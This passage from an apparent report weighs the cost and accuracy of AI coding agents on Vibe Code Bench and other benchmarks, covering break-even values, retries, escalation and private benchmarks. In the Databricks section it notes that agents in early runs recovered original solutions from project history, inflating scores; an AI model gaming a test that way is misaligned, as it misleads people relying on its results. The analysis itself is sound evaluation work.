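| $3 | **$1.87** | $1.66 | −$0.85 | −$19.62 |
| $20 | $12.74 | **$14.35** | $12.67 | −$5.43 |
| $100 | $63.91 | $74.06 | **$76.25** | $61.39 |
| $1,000 | $639.55 | $745.82 | $791.57 | **$813.07** |

Apart from ties, only a model at a corner of the frontier can be the best choice under this rule, so the calculation needs only four models. A rough estimate of V is also enough. A buyer who estimates V at $160 should choose Sol, and Sol would still be the best choice if the true value were almost three times higher or lower.

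Zellinger and Thomson reach the same rule by assigning a price to each error and minimising the cost of the run plus the expected cost of errors. The two versions always pick the same model if an application that fails all its tests costs the buyer V and a partial failure costs a proportionate share. The price of an error is difficult to estimate. In their worked example on medical diagnosis, they first put it at about $1,000, but their formula gives $333. They recommend calculating the best model for a range of prices, as in the table above.

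A study of difficult mathematics questions concludes that buyers should typically use the most powerful model, since errors in meaningful work cost far more than the model does. In its tests, reasoning models beat cheaper ones once an error cost more than a cent. But answering a question costs a fraction of a cent or a few cents, while building an application with Fable costs $22. By the figures in the December table, the study's advice is right only for an application worth more than $468, which probably includes a company's purchasing system but not a habit tracker for one person.

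#### Time spent waiting

Zellinger and Thomson also include the cost of delay. According to the leaderboard's November figures, Ember takes 2 minutes 48 seconds per application, DeepSeek 16 minutes 14 seconds and Fable 40 minutes 37 seconds. Users can ignore this delay if they have something else to do while the agent works, but if someone on $60 an hour has to sit and wait, each minute costs $1. That raises the break-even value for DeepSeek over Ember from $5 to $131 and, leaving Sol aside, for Fable over DeepSeek from $243 to $517.

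### When value does not follow the score

As Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) warn in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a Vibe Code Bench score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the applications are finished. An online shop that passes 80% of its tests may be unable to take payments, which could make it worthless to its owner. Another buyer might be happy with an application that passes the same share of tests if nobody will use the missing features.

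In results from March 2026, Tran and colleagues counted six perfect applications out of 50 from GPT-5.2 and one from GPT-5.2-Codex.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 53.5% | 37.9% |
| Cost per application | $17.75 | $4.15 |
| Cost divided by score | $33 | $11 |
| Cost per perfect application | $148 | $208 |

The cheaper model delivers three times as much score per dollar, but it costs more per perfect application. If an application's value is proportional to its score, GPT-5.2 is the better buy for applications worth more than $87. If only perfect applications have value, the threshold is $136. The counts of perfect applications, one and six, are small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they show that the two measures can favor different models.

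Sampling error is just as large a problem. In March, the standard errors of the leading models' scores were between 4 and 5 points, and Fable leads Sol by only 4.04 points. If Fable's true lead were 10 points, it would be the better buy for applications worth more than $189. That threshold would rise to $1,890 if the true lead were one point, and if there were no true lead, there would be no reason to pay for Fable. Fable's lead over Ember is almost 20 points, about three standard errors of the difference even if the two models' errors are independent, so a buyer can be confident that Fable builds better applications than Ember, but not better than Sol.

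The thresholds also depend on how the evaluator grades. In November, before the regrade, the same applications scored 83.7% for Ember, 87.7% for DeepSeek and 93.8% for Fable. The regrade lowered Ember's score by 20 points, DeepSeek's by 13 and Fable's by 10, perhaps because Ember left more small faults in workflows that otherwise worked. It also lowered the break-even value for DeepSeek over Ember from $13 to $5.

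Malo and colleagues list further costs of building software instead of buying it, including migration, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failure. If these are the same whichever model writes the code, they don't affect the choice of model, but they can still make the project a bad idea.

### Minimum scores and spending limits

Some buyers cannot put a value on an application but know what they can spend or what quality they need. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends finding the frontier first and then applying such limits, over ranking by score per dollar. Of the four models, DeepSeek is the best with a limit of $1 per application, and Sol is the best with a limit of $5.

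Minimum scores are riskier because a round number can exclude a model for no good reason. A minimum of 75% excludes DeepSeek, which misses it by 0.36 points, and raises the price from $0.58 to $3.23. A minimum of 80% excludes Sol, which misses it by 0.52 points, and raises the price to $22.13. Both shortfalls are about a tenth of a standard error.

A buyer with many applications to build can reduce the effect by mixing models. Sending 7.4% of the jobs to Sol and the rest to DeepSeek gives an expected score of 75% for about 78 cents per application. Mixing doesn't help a buyer who needs only one application.

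### Several cheap attempts in place of one expensive one

One application from Fable costs as much as 443 from Ember, but someone has to check which of them work. If each check costs $2, a checked attempt costs $2.05 with Ember, $2.58 with DeepSeek and $24.13 with Fable. One from Fable then costs about as much as nine from DeepSeek or twelve from Ember.

If attempts are independent, at least one of n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as with retries on HumanEval.

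The December table does not give the share of applications that work completely, so these figures assume that DeepSeek gets 30% of them right. Nine independent attempts would produce at least one working application 96% of the time. The average bill would be $8.25, because the buyer can stop at the first success. On these assumptions, Fable would have to get nearly every application right to compete.

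#### Failures that repeat

Independence is a poor assumption, because some applications are harder than others. The table shows three ways a model could get 30% of first attempts right.

| How the difficulty is spread | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 9 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance on every application | 30% | 66% | 96% |
| 60% chance on half, none on the rest | 30% | 47% | 50% |
| Certain success on 30%, none on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

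In the middle case, retries also raise the cost of each working application. With one checked attempt per application, the buyer pays $8.60 for each one that works. With up to nine attempts, the buyer pays about $27.50, because that includes all nine attempts at every application that DeepSeek cannot build.

Real agents resemble the middle case more than the first. The average completion rate on Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests was 51%, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 71% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 51% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded 99.7% of the time.

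*The Retry Tax* (2026) examines how retrying a task can raise the cost per completion, mainly using the repeated SWE-bench Verified runs that Bjarnason and colleagues released. One configuration in that data, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks with one attempt and 52.9% with five. These rates imply 2.9 attempts per solved task when each task gets a single attempt, and between 5.8 and 6.9 when each gets up to five, stopping at the first success. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have stayed at 2.9.

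Retries can still help. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) attributes 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue, so many failures are bad luck, and another attempt might succeed. These failures are hard to identify, because programs that predict failure from the record of a run mostly detect hard issues and weak models, for which a retry is less likely to help.

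A buyer can at least use the failures seen so far. In the middle case of the table, the first attempt has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the application is more likely to be one that DeepSeek cannot build, and the chance falls to 17%. It is 8% after two failures and 4% after three. Another attempt is worth its price only if

chance of success × V > cost of a checked attempt.

At $2.58 per attempt and a value of $50, the buyer should make three attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also cites earlier work in which the best number of attempts was often small when the check could make mistakes.

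#### Checks that make mistakes

Suppose a check accepts every working application and also accepts a share f of the broken ones. If the buyer keeps trying until something passes, and p is the same for every application, the chance that the accepted application works is

p / (p + (1 − p) · f).

Allowing more attempts makes the buyer more likely to accept an application, but it doesn't change the chance that the accepted application works, because the number of attempts does not appear in this formula. With p at 30% and f at 10%, that chance is 81%. A model with p at 60% and the same f would reach 94%.

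When some applications are harder than others, more attempts can do harm. If DeepSeek cannot build an application at all, any version the buyer accepts is broken. At a false acceptance rate of 10%, nine attempts give the buyer a 61% chance of accepting a broken application.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) also found that, on short programming tasks, weaker models were more likely to write code that passed the basic tests but failed more thorough ones. For some weak models, even the answers that passed the basic tests were right less often than a single answer from GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o's accuracy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* replicated the link between low accuracy and false passes on three sets of programming problems. A check that is good enough for Fable's applications may therefore be too lenient for Ember's.

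Tests can also reject correct work, so the buyer pays for extra attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, describes both kinds of error in software tests. Without any check, the main alternative is to take the most common answer. This fails when correct answers are rare, and the same study found many mathematics problems on which they appeared only rarely among 10,000 samples. Erol and colleagues found that voting among three or four answers did not lower the frontier cost-of-pass on any of their six datasets. Voting is even less practical for web applications, because two good ones rarely have the same code.

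The $2 price applies only if somebody has already written the tests. Vals AI has detailed workflows for each application, but a customer starts with only an idea of what the application should do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes labelling an experiment "oracle-assisted" if it retries only when the benchmark's own grader reports a failure. Without that label, readers would underestimate the cost of deciding when to retry.

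### Starting cheap and escalating

Instead of repeating the cheap model, a buyer can move to an expensive one when the cheap one fails, like the escalation baseline that Kapoor and colleagues tested on HumanEval. If a checked attempt costs a with the cheap model and b with the expensive one, and the cheap model succeeds with probability p, the average bill is

a + (1 − p) · b.

This is less than b whenever p is greater than a/b. Trying Ember before Fable therefore saves money on average if Ember gets more than 8.5% of applications right, and trying DeepSeek before Fable does so if DeepSeek gets more than 10.7% right. DeepSeek is the better first choice if its success rate is at least 2.2 percentage points higher than Ember's.

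*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) studies the same policy with one model at two levels of reasoning effort, including on DeepSWE's 113 tasks. A task counts as solved if either attempt succeeds, so escalation cannot solve fewer tasks than high effort alone. This holds only if a reliable outside check judges the first attempt and the second attempt starts fresh. If the check accepts broken applications, escalation will deliver some of Ember's failures on tasks that Fable might have solved.

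Falling back on a stronger model also helps less because models tend to fail on the same jobs. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, all ten models failed the same 16% of chains on the first attempt, or about 45 of 280. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Stronger models mostly completed the same chains as weaker ones, plus some others. The jobs that reach Fable after a cheaper model has failed are therefore harder than average, and its success rate on them will be lower than its score suggests. For a job of modest value, it may be better to give up after the cheap attempt.

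Some questions are hard for every model, which helps explain why cascades of more than two models add so little. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades drawn from eight models on five sets of questions, including one of programming problems. Each cascade moved to a more expensive model when a confidence score was low. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and added at most 0.43 points. In simulations, a third model helped if the score reflected only whether the current model was right. The gain disappeared when the score also reflected difficulty shared by all the models, because the cascade then passed on many questions that the later models also got wrong.

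Zellinger and Thomson's results are less favourable to cascades. A large model alone usually did better than a small model backed by the large one once an error cost as little as ten cents. The result depended on how well the small model's uncertainty predicted its errors. With Llama 3.1 405B as the small model, the cascade did better even at $10,000 per error, although that model was fairly weak on its own.

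Both studies rely on the model's confidence instead of testing its answer. A check that operates the finished application should be a much better signal, so the case for escalating from Ember or DeepSeek to Fable is stronger than these results suggest. The case is weak without such a check, because the confidence ratings from the coding agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested were no better than chance.

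### How quickly the prices date

In March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex led Vibe Code Bench with a score of 61.8% at $11.91 per application. By November, Ember had scored 83.7% under the same grading at five cents per application, about 1/240 of the price.

The top model's cost rose from $11.91 to $22.13 over the same period, and each extra point of accuracy at the top also costs more than it did. In March, the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.3-Codex was worthwhile for an application worth more than $77. In November, still under the old grading, the last step on the frontier was from Gemini 4 Argon to Fable 5.2, and it was worthwhile only for an application worth more than about $750. By then, cheap models had improved so much that an expensive one added less accuracy.

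A buyer who valued an application at $100 should therefore have chosen GPT-5.3-Codex in March and DeepSeek in November. The switch would have raised the score by 26 points and cut the cost by 95%. The best models can also get cheaper to run. Claude Fable 5 cost $41.71 per application and scored 90.4%, while Fable 5.2 scores 93.8% for about half as much.

Costs on older benchmarks have fallen similarly. Malo and colleagues report that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of the Aider coding benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025, a 39-fold drop that amounts to halving about every six weeks. How fast the cost falls depends partly on the target score, because there is more room for savings when only the most expensive models can reach it at first. Erol and colleagues found slower declines between May 2024 and February 2025, when the frontier cost-of-pass halved every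 2.6 months on one set of mathematics problems and every 7.1 months on AIME.

Because of these price falls, a cost comparison even six months old is a poor basis for a purchase. A customer who signs a year's contract for one model also gives up the chance to switch when a cheaper one performs as well.

### A test on the buyer's own code

A public table also describes somebody else's tasks. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, explain how the software company Databricks built a benchmark from its own engineers' work. Any company with a history of tested code changes could follow the same steps:

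1. Collect recent changes that people wrote and the company merged, keep those with good tests that affect only a few modules, and cover the languages and kinds of work the company actually has.
2. Rewrite each change's description as a request that states the goal and any constraints but does not give away the solution.
3. Hold back the tests, and review every task by hand. Databricks rewrote tests that would have rejected valid alternatives, such as one that required an exact string.
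4. Cut the agent off from the project's history. In early runs, agents could recover the original solution from it, and some models' scores looked too good to be true.
5. Run each model in the harnesses that engineers use, apply the hidden tests when the agent reports that it has finished, and record the cost of each task.

Gaba and colleagues did not use a language model as a judge, because in their experience it rewards answers that sound right.

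Their results differ from the public ones enough to change which model a buyer would choose. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 was statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.8 and cost $1.28 per task, compared with $1.94 for Opus. On Vibe Code Bench in November, GLM 5.2 was 19 points behind Opus 4.8. A model that is too weak to build an application from nothing may be good enough to change a few modules in a large codebase.

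Price lists were misleading too. Opus 4.8 cost about 1.7 times as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens. Sonnet completed 81% of the tasks at $2.09 each, while Opus completed 87% at $1.94. If the tasks are pass or fail and the two runs are independent, it takes about 290 tasks for a six-point gap at this level to be significant at 95% confidence. At around $2 a task, that is less than $600 per configuration, probably much less than the cost of the engineers' time to prepare the tasks.

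In some cases, changing the harness changed the cost per task by more than a factor of two without affecting quality. Pi was often the cheapest harness because it sent the model about a third as much context per turn. The saving was similar on Vibe Code Bench, where in November GPT-5.5 scored 69.9% at $16.66 in OpenHands and 67.4% at $5.93 in Factory's harness. A buyer who compares models in only one harness would miss these savings.

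Databricks also found that about a quarter of its engineers' requests to agents were simple and around 60% were of medium difficulty, yet the engineers' default models were the most expensive. The company decided to send more routine work to small models such as Haiku and GPT 5.4 Mini. This is better than mixing models at random because some requests, such as changing a configuration setting, are recognisably easy before anyone pays for an attempt.

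Databricks has a commercial interest in some of these conclusions. Gaba and colleagues write that only a mix of tools can give the best performance for the money, and they promote two Databricks products, Unity AI Gateway and Omnigent, for choosing and switching between models and harnesses. In a separate comparison on 401 data tasks, Databricks ranked its own agent, Genie Code, as the most accurate, at 76.6%, and the cheapest, at $0.55 per task. The closest competitor, which it calls only "Coding Agent 1", scored 72.1% at $1.09. Databricks chose the tasks, estimated the prices and sells Genie Code, and readers cannot rerun the comparison because the competing products are unnamed. The procedure for building a private benchmark is more useful to other buyers than either ranking, because they can apply it without relying on Databricks' results.
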